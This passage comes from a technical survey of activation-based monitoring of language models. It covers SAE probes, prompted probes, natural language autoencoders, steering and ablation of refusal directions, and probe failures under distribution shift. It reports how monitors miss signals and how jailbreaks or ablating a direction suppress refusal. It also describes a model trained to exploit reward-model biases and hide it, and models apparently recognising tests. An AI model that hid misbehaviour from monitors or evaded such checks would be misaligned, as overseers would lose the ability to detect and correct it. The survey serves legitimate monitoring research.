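The decoder adds 3 × (1, 0) and 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and recovers (4.2, 1.6) exactly. Each row of the encoder is a linear probe with negative scores set to zero. The medicine row cancels out formality, as logistic regression did in the earlier toy data, but without labeled medical texts.

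The penalty on strengths makes the SAE underestimate them. If one entry would reproduce an activation perfectly at strength 3, the loss at strength z is (3 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 3 − λ/2. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) introduces a variant designed to reduce such problems. Another solution is a *top-k rule*, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. With k = 1, the toy SAE would keep only medicine and rebuild the activation as (3, 0), with no formality.

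### What a label claims

Training produces directions without labels. To label one, researchers usually collect the passages on which it is most active and ask a person or a language model what those passages have in common. They then check how well the label predicts the direction's activity on other passages. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that this check cannot distinguish a label for what the direction responds to from a label for something correlated with it.

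For example, if an entry's top passages are all contracts, "legal text" is a reasonable hypothesis, but the entry might respond to the word "shall", to numbered clauses, or only to contracts in English. Testing it on a court judgment without "shall", club rules full of "shall", and a French lease would help to distinguish these possibilities.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports wrong labels and misleading entries. One entry picked out Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another separated ChatGPT text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

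### Prompted probes and SAE probes at OpenAI

An *SAE probe* is a classifier that takes an SAE's strengths as input instead of the raw activation. The strengths contain no information that isn't already in the activation, but an SAE trained on billions of unlabelled tokens might put that information in a form that a classifier can learn from with fewer labelled examples.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested this at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. They also tested *prompted probing*, in which they put the passage into a new message and add a question about it, such as "Does the passage contain violence?" A linear probe then reads the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer yes or no.

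| Method | Labelled examples | Extra computation for each conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model and comparing its scores for "Yes" and "No" | None | The model rereads the conversation and the question |
| Plain linear probe on the last token | Needed | Almost none |
| Prompted probe | Needed | The model rereads the conversation and the question |
| SAE probe | Needed | The SAE's encoder, after costly training |

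Prompted probing loses much of the computational savings of probes, but how much depends on where the instruction goes. If it comes before the passage, the model has to reprocess the passage for each category. If it comes only afterwards, the model can process the passage once and reuse the result. For a 1,000-token conversation with 20 categories and 40-token instructions, this reduces the total from 20,800 tokens to about 1,800. Tillman and Mossing put the instruction only at the end because this worked almost as well.

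Tillman and Mossing's SAE had about half a million entries, and a top-k rule allowed 64 to be active at each token. They trained it on 136 billion tokens, then on another 7.7 billion from conversations. The SAE probe took each entry's highest strength anywhere in the passage, kept the 1,000 entries whose averages differed most between the two classes, and applied logistic regression to them. For the probe, they replaced the top-k rule with a fixed threshold, which lets a monitor compute only the entries it needs.

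They used four tasks. For harassment and violence, they had 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand. For factual errors, they had GPT-4o answer a set of difficult questions five times each, and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong. The fourth task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

Prompted probing needed the fewest labelled examples to do well. With plenty of examples, the SAE probe performed about as well, and on most tasks both did better than the plain probe. Asking the model directly was a strong baseline when labels were scarce, but any of the three probes could beat it with enough training data. The probes' lead was largest on factual errors, where the model had to recognise its own mistakes to answer correctly.

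The exception was film reviews, where the SAE probe did worse than the plain probe when there were few examples. An SAE-based probe that read only the last token was competitive there. Tillman and Mossing suspect that the last token already summarises a review's sentiment, so the other tokens mostly add noise. They think the question in prompted probing makes the model gather the relevant information at the last token, while taking each entry's highest strength across the tokens gathers it by a fixed rule. This would also explain why combining the two methods brought little further improvement.

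They recommend prompted probing when compute is available at run time, an SAE probe when it is available only beforehand, and a plain probe when it is available at neither point. However, they didn't compare these methods with a model fine-tuned for each task, and mention that a much smaller fine-tuned moderation model matched or slightly beat their best results. They also put little effort into wording the questions and didn't let the model reason before answering, so asking the model could probably work better.

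Tillman and Mossing are also concerned that a model that had learned to hide its misbehaviour might take the monitoring question used in prompted probing as a cue to hide it. A plain probe gives no such cue because it reads activations from the original conversation.

### Stronger baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues came to a less favourable view of SAE probes after testing them on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. In most comparisons, they picked the method with the best validation AUROC for each dataset, then measured whether including SAE probes among the candidates improved results on new data. With ample, balanced training data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. It also brought no average improvement when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In a direct comparison on mislabelled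 data, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression.

The SAE probes' results depended heavily on pooling across tokens. When all the probes used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When only the SAE probes could use every token, they won on 19.6%. This fell to 8.7% when the comparison included an attention probe on the raw activations, which can also use every token.

The same effect may account for part of the SAE probe's lead at OpenAI, because Tillman and Mossing's plain probe read only the last token and they did not try an attention probe. They did try taking the maximum of each number in the raw activations across tokens, but this didn't help because the result can point in a direction that no token had. For example, two tokens with activations (3, −1) and (−1, 3) give (3, 3). An SAE's strengths can be pooled this way because each one is meant to stand for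 something on its own.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in March 2025. They tried to detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests wrapped in jailbreaks that the probes had not seen in training. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE entry could fit the training data, but a probe with about 20 entries could. That probe did well on prompts similar to the training data and clearly worse on the new ones. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

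Smith and colleagues responded by giving SAE research a lower priority. They suggest two explanations for the result. The model may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept, in which case the linear probe succeeds by combining many other concepts. Alternatively, the model may represent the concept, and the SAE may have failed to learn it. Either way, an operator who only wants to detect harmful requests has reason to choose the linear probe.

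### How entries miss their own concept

A large SAE can split one concept across several entries. Where a small SAE has an entry for medicine, a larger one might have entries for drug doses, surgery and medical billing. A monitor that reads only the drug-dose entry would miss most medical texts. Combining the entries solves this only if the operator finds them all.

In a related failure called *feature absorption*, a general entry is inactive on cases that a more specific entry covers. Suppose texts about cancer usually contain medicine at strength 3 and cancer at strength 2, along perpendicular directions. Using both entries incurs a penalty of 5λ. A single entry pointing along the combination can rebuild the same activation at strength √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6, for a penalty of 3.6λ. Training therefore favours the combined entry, and the "medicine" entry may be inactive on texts about cancer,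 even though it works well elsewhere.

An entry can also be narrower than its label. Kantamneni and colleagues studied one labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. The entry did not activate on the French phrase.

Finally, the SAE may discard information a monitor needs. Smith and colleagues tested this by training linear probes on the rebuilt activations x̂ instead of the originals. These probes did significantly worse on new jailbreaks, so the missing part, x − x̂, seems to have contained useful information about harmful intent. The SAE's training gives no special weight to such information. Leaving out a direction that contributes little to the length of most activations can add little to the reconstruction error, even if that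 direction matters for safety.

### Personal data at Rakuten

The main example of SAE probes outperforming other probes in practice comes from a vendor, the interpretability company Goodfire. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system that Goodfire developed with Rakuten, a Japanese technology group. The system looks for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to Rakuten's AI agents, so that Rakuten can remove them before further processing. Goodfire says that Rakuten deployed the system and that this is the first known use of SAEs for guardrails at a company.

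The probes read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, which runs alongside the main model, through an SAE with 32,768 entries. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained them only on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones. The SAE probes found more of the personal data in the real messages than probes on raw activations, and their performance dropped less between synthetic and real data. Attention probes came closer to the SAE probes but still did worse. Goodfire suggests that its dictionary, which is smaller than those in earlier studies, may have caused less splitting, and that judging individual tokens in two languages may suit SAEs better than judging whole prompts. On English text alone, the SAE probes did not beat the others.

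The choice of classifier may also have helped the SAE. Goodfire used a random forest on the SAE's feature strengths and XGBoost on the raw activations. Both build decision trees that split the data on one number at a time. Such splits suit SAE features, which may each represent a concept, better than raw activations, where a concept is usually spread over many numbers. Goodfire says it also tried logistic regression and kept the classifier that worked best for each input, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

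Goodfire also reports that its probe reached an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% for the same Llama model when prompted to find the personal data. This comparison provides little evidence about SAEs in particular, since the probe had learned from labelled examples and the prompted model had not. Larger prompted models performed about as well as the probe but cost 10 to 500 times as much. DeBERTa, a smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task, matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of personal data and beat it when partial matches counted. Goodfire argues for the probes on the grounds that an operator can add new ones without retraining the rest.

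### Finding what nobody thought to label

One reply to these results is that probing is the wrong test for SAEs, because they may reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. A linear probe can detect only what someone has labelled. In an online exchange about DeepMind's results, Sam Marks argued that even an SAE that perfectly separated a model's activations into understandable concepts might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. On this view, weak probing results are poor evidence of how well SAEs identify concepts.

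There is some evidence that SAEs are useful for discovery. Smith and colleagues used SAE entries to find that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and corrected this before training their final probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found an entry that exposed mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset. They later found that ordinary logistic regression could reveal the same errors and would also have exposed the full stops in the ChatGPT data. An SAE still has the practical advantage of providing many separate clues at once, rather than the one clue a single classifier provides.

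An operator could use both, first searching an SAE's entries for unexpected patterns in traffic, then collecting labelled examples of any that matter and training a linear probe on the raw activations. The SAE's errors would cause the operator to miss some patterns, but would not carry over into the probe's alarms.

### Describing activations in words

An SAE can describe an activation only as a mixture of entries from a fixed dictionary, and someone still has to interpret those entries. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the dictionary with English. The *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), developed at Anthropic, uses two adapted copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* takes one activation, h, and writes a short description, z. The *reconstructor* takes only z and outputs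 AR(z), an estimate of h.

Both begin with supervised training on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which received a passage and described what a language model would need to consider to predict the next words. The two copies then train together. The reconstructor learns by regression to reduce the squared error ‖h − AR(z)‖², while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a lower error. A penalty for drifting too far from its initial writing style helps to keep the descriptions readable. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

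FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

This score is 0 for a system that always guesses the mean activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. It was typically 0.3–0.4 after the supervised stage and 0.6–0.8 in the finished NLAs for three Claude models.

But a good reconstruction does not guarantee that the description is true. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description only has to identify the activation, and could do so while misstating what the activation represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the reconstruction objective does not require descriptions to be readable or accurate, so they checked the descriptions in other ways.

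The researchers checked for a hidden code between the two copies by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so it seems to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers also checked the descriptions' claims about the input text and found that many were false. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about a passage's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. False claims did not become rarer with training.

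Claims about what a model believes are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this method found such signs on 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would produce the same pattern, even if the model had no belief about being tested. The results are evidence that NLAs detect something that distinguishes tests from normal use, but they don't establish what it is.

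An auditing game was a more practical test. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor then had to find the motive behind the model's odd behaviours. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without one, even when they had other tools. SAEs revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive that connected them. This is some evidence in favour of text descriptions for discovery, although auditors with NLAs still failed in most attempts.

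Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions help with things a model can't readily report. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B was better at identifying a writer's native language, a writer's age group or a book's historical period from the descriptions than from the text itself. The more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text already contained the information. In another test, they used descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor a better NLA design improved these judgements beyond the level reached early in training. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

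### Monitor or audit tool

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing one layer's activations for every token of a 1,000-token conversation would take about 500,000 tokens. Another model would then have to judge the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and Anthropic says it is also impractical to use NLAs for large-scale monitoring during training.

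Sampling tokens reduces computation but can miss relevant passages. In a test where Claude could resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test, yet the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of the text did. The 50 sampled tokens apparently often missed the few sentences that expressed this suspicion. Sampling more tokens would catch more of these sentences but would also create more chances for a false alarm, as taking the highest of 55 harm scores does.

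Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. With 64 tokens in each average, the 1,000-token conversation would need 16 descriptions, or about 8,000 tokens. When Qwen3-8B had invented a result, wider averages made the invention easier to detect until they extended beyond the invented passage. But wider averages made it harder to recover a secret word that showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply. Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims in the descriptions with a short final round of training that rewarded true statements and penalised false ones, but longer training of this kind made the descriptions vague.

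Most reported uses of NLAs are therefore in audits, where a researcher can examine a few transcripts and check each finding by other means. For example, when early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. This led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. An NLA can remain useful after small updates to a model, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports little loss in variance explained on lightly fine-tuned versions. In a live system, an NLA could describe the few conversations flagged by a probe that takes less compute, though a reviewer would have to check its descriptions against the transcript.

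## Whether changing a direction changes behaviour

A probe can find a concept that has no effect on what the model writes. Activations carry more information than the next word depends on. A model that is adding two numbers may still carry the language of the question in its activations, although the sum is the same in any language. Let g(x) measure some aspect of the output, such as how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no", when the activation at one layer is x. For a small step α along a direction d of length 1,

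g(x + αd) ≈ g(x) + α d·∇g(x)

where the gradient ∇g(x) points the way g rises fastest. A probe's direction depends on how the training texts differ, while the gradient depends on what the later layers do with the activation. If the two are perpendicular, the probe can be accurate even though small moves along its direction leave the output unchanged.

### Adding a direction and projecting it out

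Researchers test for use by changing the activation and letting the model carry on from there. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction:

x′ = x + αd

*Projection*, also called ablation, removes whatever lies along it:

x′ = x − (d·x)d

With d = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (3, 1), the score d·x is 2.6. Steering with α = 2 adds 2d to x, which gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises the score to 4.6. Projecting d out of x gives (1.44, −1.08) and lowers the score to 0.

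A score of 0 may itself be unusual. If ordinary texts score around 5, projection moves them all to a place the model rarely encounters, and the output may change for that reason alone. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) therefore uses a version that subtracts only the deviation from the mean activation μ, so that every text gets the average score:

x′ = x − (d·(x − μ))d

Steering shows whether a push along d is enough to change the behaviour, while projection shows whether the behaviour depends on d. Steering needs a control because any large enough push can disrupt a model. *Steering the Language Axis* compares each push with one of the same length in a random direction. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one being tested.

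A failed intervention is harder to interpret. The activations may hold the same information along other directions, as they did when Shah and colleagues removed their harm directions and then trained a second set of probes, which worked nearly as well as the first. Later layers may also reconstruct the information that was removed.

### Readable concepts that give little control

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a domain concept that could be read from a model's activations but not reliably controlled by steering. A linear probe on a Qwen model separated hazardous medical cases from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.982, yet the model's answers missed 79 of 144 hazards. Steering with sparse-autoencoder features corrected none of the misses, although 3,695 features were associated with hazards. Another steering method corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made 4 of the 65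 correct answers wrong. The paper also puts the gap between the model's internal knowledge and its output at 53 percentage points. This figure, which doesn't affect the steering results, appears to subtract the share of hazards caught (45%) from the AUROC, a different measure.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout perfectly recovered the truth from a model that never answered truthfully when it faced a rival. Pushing the model's activations slightly along the readout's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at each strength. Because the model already gave no truthful answers without the push, the experiment could only have detected an increase.

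Other directions do affect behaviour. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used 200 questions to fit a direction for whether a model's answer is correct, then tested it on 617 others. On Qwen2-7B, the strongest pushes either way along this direction produced results 9.1 percentage points apart, while control directions had no significant effect. Five other models also responded more to the learned direction than to the controls.

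A direction can also affect behaviour through only some of its components. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth on Gemma-2-9B, using prompts that told the model to judge factual statements wrongly. They ranked the entries of an SAE in two ways. The first ranking used |w·dᵢ|, the absolute dot product of the probe's weights and the direction of entry i. The second used the average size of a gradient that measures how much a small change in the entry's strength would shift the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 200 entries in the two rankings had 22 in common, a small overlap but more than the 2.4 or so expected by chance.

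They then subtracted groups of entries from the activations. Removing 54 entries that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 27% of statements. The rate was about 6% for entries that ranked high only for the probe, and 1% for random ones. On statements not used in the ranking, the rates were closer together, at 12%, 8.5% and 1% respectively.

Some of the difference comes from how the shared entries were selected, since the gradient had already identified them as affecting the answer. The overlap |w·dᵢ| also ignores how active an entry is. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 entries by their actual contribution to the probe's score, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers, against 6.1% for the 16 with the largest overlap. The probe's score therefore depends more on features the model uses than the probe's weights alone suggest. But removing the shared entries didn't make the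 model more honest. In one run, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", whether or not that was the right answer.

### Refusal, from one direction to several

The best-known causal result comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, removing a single direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model refused to list three health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous. Changing behaviour both ways is stronger evidence that the models use the direction than a probe's accuracy could provide.

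It doesn't follow that the direction is the only one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole regions of directions with the same effect. They describe these regions as cones:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

The vectors b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular, and any mixture of them with non-negative weights should affect refusal. These mixtures form a cone. The weights can't be negative because a negative amount of one vector would work against the others. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, although more of the sampled directions had weak effects as the number of dimensions rose.

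Perpendicular directions may not act independently. If r·v = 0, removing v from an activation leaves its score on r unchanged at that layer. But the next layer computes its update from the altered activation, and that update may change the score on r. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this between two perpendicular refusal directions. They then searched for directions that didn't disturb each other at any layer and found several that still affected refusal. They optimised all of these towards the same target responses, so the directions may represent less distinct mechanisms than the geometry suggests.

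Models also refuse for different reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests beyond a model's abilities and questions too incomplete to answer. The directions were distinct, with a typical cosine of 0.4–0.6 between pairs, yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect. On Gemma-2-9B, each one raised the refusal rate to at least 92%, both on prompts that called for a refusal and on harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as a moral objection, a reminder that the model isn't human, or a short expression of confusion.

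Differences are hard to see at such high rates, but Joad and colleagues report similar trade-offs at lower strengths too. The directions differed more under projection, where removing one category's direction often left refusals in other categories in place. Two directions can therefore represent different things even if adding either one has the same effect.

### Directions compared as detectors

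A detection test might tell directions apart if steering can't. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 11 tasks and four models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Each task included prompts with and without a given concept, such as requests for C++ versus Python, or toxic versus harmless messages.

Hsu and colleagues compared directions from three methods: recursive feature machines (RFMs), LoRA and ReFT. An RFM fits a nonlinear predictor of the concept label, measures which changes to an activation alter the prediction most, gives those changes more weight and fits the predictor again. The direction is the leading eigenvector of the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the prediction at example i. This is the direction along which the predictions are most sensitive overall. LoRA and ReFT are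 fine-tuning methods that train a small addition to a model while freezing the rest. Hsu and colleagues used the simplest version of each, which pushes the activations along one learned direction per layer.

To test a direction as a detector, they projected each prompt's last-token activation onto it, which gave one number per prompt. They fitted a linear model to these numbers on up to 100 labelled prompts and tested it on up to 100 others. They repeated this with random directions and with a single entry of the activation. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models, averaged over the 11 tasks, where guessing gives about 50%.

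| Direction | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 93–97% | 98–99% |
| LoRA | 70–74% | 90–97% |
| ReFT | 68–74% | 89–96% |
| Random (Gaussian) | 66–68% | 87–95% |
| Single entry | 64–69% | 87–92% |

LoRA and ReFT both changed the models' behaviour effectively, but their directions detected the concepts only slightly better than random directions did. Their directions were also nearly perpendicular to the RFM directions, with average cosines of 0.01–0.05.

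The result for random directions is more surprising. Suppose the mean activations of two classes differ by a vector of length 10 in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Along a random direction, the means typically differ by about 10/√10,000, or 0.1. If the texts in each class vary along that direction with a standard deviation of 0.05, the means are two standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them classifies about 84% of texts correctly. With a standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy falls to about 54%. A random direction can therefore separate the classes when they differ consistently across much of the space, even if it doesn't represent the concept in any useful sense.

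In nine of the 11 tasks, researchers made the two classes by putting the same material into two different prompt templates, so a detector could succeed by recognising the wording. The exceptions were ToxicChat and JailbreakBench, which are also the tasks closest to what a safety monitor has to do. Averaged over layers, the RFM directions reached 80–86% on ToxicChat, compared with nearly 100% on a set of maths problems. LoRA and ReFT reached only 54–60% on ToxicChat.

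The scores for the best layer call for even more caution. If the best layer was chosen using the test prompts, its score is likely to be partly luck, because there are up to 80 layers and at most 100 test prompts. Random directions also reach about 90% accuracy, so a score of 90% at the best layer is weak evidence for a direction. A detector's score should be compared with the scores of random directions as well as with 50%.

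The comparison between methods was also uneven. Hsu and colleagues fitted the RFM directions to 50–200 prompts labelled with the concept being tested. LoRA and ReFT learned from ten example completions per task, too few to determine thousands of numbers per layer reliably, and were trained to produce the right text rather than to recognise a prompt. LoRA and ReFT also each have a part that reads the activation and a part that writes to it. The test used only the direction for writing, although the reading part might have made a better detector.

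Their steering results support the same separation between control and meaning. With a fixed strength, random directions left Qwen2.5-7B's average score at 32%, about where it was without steering, while RFM directions raised it to 65%. Hsu and colleagues then let the strength depend on the activation,

x′ = x + (c·x + c₀)d,

and learned c and c₀ from the ten completions. RFM directions now reached 87%, but random ones reached 72%. The learned vector c can work out when and how hard to push, so d only has to be something the later layers respond to. Successful steering of this kind is poor evidence that d represents the concept.

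### Detecting, steering and silencing

In a 2026 forum post, an independent researcher argues that detecting a behaviour, steering it, and silencing it by projection are different jobs, and that the best direction for one may fail at another. In the earlier toy data, for example, logistic regression classified all six texts correctly with the direction (1, −1). But making a text medical adds (2, 0) to its activation, and projecting out (1, −1) leaves (1, 1), which is 71% as long as the original shift. Projecting out the difference of means, (2, 0), removes the shift entirely, although that direction classifies the texts less accurately.

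The author computed directions by both methods for refusal and for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Every direction could steer the corresponding behaviour, but projecting out only some of them reduced it.

| Model and behaviour | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Reduced | Reduced |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Rose by 3 points | Reduced |
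| Llama-3, sycophancy | Reduced | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Not reduced | Not reduced at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

The post attributes the failures of the difference of means to a confound. If the medical texts in the toy data were all formal and the others all casual, the difference of means would be (6, 4), and projecting it out would leave 55% of the medical shift. The author therefore proposes first removing the direction along which texts of the same class vary most, and then recomputing the difference of means. If the cosine between the old and new versions is at least 0.80, the operator keeps the old one, and otherwise switches to the new one. Because the cosine only selects a direction, the operator still has to project it out and check whether the behaviour changes by more than chance would explain. The author reports that, across 22 cases, the full procedure found a working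 direction in all 17 where one existed and correctly raised an alarm in the other five.

This is one author's unreviewed result on two behaviours, and the author chose the cut-off of 0.80 using the same 22 cases. The post reports that detection reached an AUROC of at least 0.91, but its table gives 0.49 for the difference of means on Mistral. Since that direction can't detect refusal, it tells us little about whether directions that detect a behaviour well can also silence it. The general claim is plausible, because the toy data shows that a direction can do one of the three jobs well and another badly, but the post can't establish how often this happens in practice.

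### Whether a monitor needs causal evidence

A monitor can work without causal evidence. The argument for requiring it is that a signal with no role in the behaviour is less likely to keep tracking the target in a new setting. Suppose a phishing probe really measures urgency, and 90% of phishing messages but only 10% of harmless ones are urgent. The probe works until a customer starts sending payment reminders, which are harmless but mostly urgent. If the model relied on a direction to write phishing messages, the score along that direction would still change when the model wrote one in the new setting, unless it had another way of producing the message.

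This argument is strongest for monitors of the model's own conduct, such as lying or breaking a policy, and weaker for domain concepts. To tell whether a conversation is about cybersecurity, an operator needs a stable link between the text and the activation, but interventions test the link between the activation and the output. The medical-hazard probe could have made a useful alarm because it detected something that the model's answers failed to reflect.

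Evidence that a model uses a direction also doesn't show that the direction represents the right thing. A model might itself judge seriousness by words such as "emergency", and a direction that tracked those words would then pass a causal test but still cause false alarms. A direction can also control a behaviour other than the one a monitor needs to detect. Arditi and colleagues found that one type of jailbreak suppresses the refusal direction, so a monitor that relied on it could miss a successful attack. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. Models could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had stopped them refusing it, which makes harmfulness the better thing to monitor, even though refusal affects the reply more directly.

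Requiring causal evidence would therefore rule out some useful detectors and allow some poor ones. Causal findings can also become outdated, since Anthropic has reported that the causal effects of individual features in Claude Mythos Preview often changed during later training. It makes sense to require such evidence when an operator plans to use the direction for steering or projection, or claims that an alarm reveals why the model acted. If an alarm only has to sort conversations, testing the probe on new users, topics and wording addresses the risk more directly. Interventions can still help to choose between two probes that do equally well on the available data.

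## What happens when the data change

A deployed monitor processes texts that its developers did not collect. The difference between the training data and the live data is called a *distribution shift*. Researchers simulate this shift by training a probe on one dataset and testing it on another, and their results range from almost no loss in performance to almost total failure.

### Harmful prompts from a new source

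In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025; not the group behind *PVDetector*) report some of the worst results. They trained a support vector machine on the last token's activation at the last layer. Each training set combined one collection of harmful prompts with one of harmless prompts. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

For the outside test, the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The harmless test prompts came from Dolly and the harmful ones from HarmBench and AdvBench. The table gives accuracy for some of the 14 combinations of model and training set.

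| Model and harmful training set | Same source | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 95.2% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 87.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% |

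Wang and colleagues describe accuracy drops of 15 to 99 percentage points. Across all 14 combinations, accuracy fell by 56 to 99 points on the harmful datasets but by only 4 to 21 on Dolly, so the probes mainly failed by classifying harmful prompts as harmless. Probes did no better on larger models or at the first or middle layer.

Several follow-up experiments investigated the cause. A naive Bayes classifier using only words and short word sequences scored 84–100% on same-source tests, so vocabulary alone nearly separated the training collections. GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of the prompts while keeping their grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". These prompts were now harmless, but the probes still flagged 63–92% of them. When GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts, the probes classified 83–100% correctly. However, they flagged 40–80% of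 the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness. The evidence for this is good, but in the probes' training data, phrasing may have distinguished harmful from harmless requests as well as content did. The experiments provide weaker evidence about probes trained on harmful and harmless requests with the same phrasing. Testing paraphrases of the original harmful prompts would also help, since rewording by GPT-4o might lower a prompt's score regardless of what the prompt asks for.

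Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models were right on at least 96.5% of each dataset. The researchers take this to mean that the probes failed to use knowledge the models had. But asking the question changes the activations, as in the prompted probing that Tillman and Mossing tested, so the models' answers don't establish that a probe could have found the same information at the end of the prompt alone.

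### Lost direction or misplaced threshold

A probe can fail on new data because its direction no longer separates the classes, or because all the scores have shifted relative to its threshold. Suppose that harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The AUROC is 0.92, and a threshold of 0.72 catches 90% of harmful prompts. If every score in a new dataset is 2 lower, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the old threshold catches only 24%. Lowering the threshold by 2 restores the original performance. If the two averages had instead moved closer to each other, no threshold would restore that performance. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, also distinguishes changes in ranking from changes in the detection rate at a chosen threshold.

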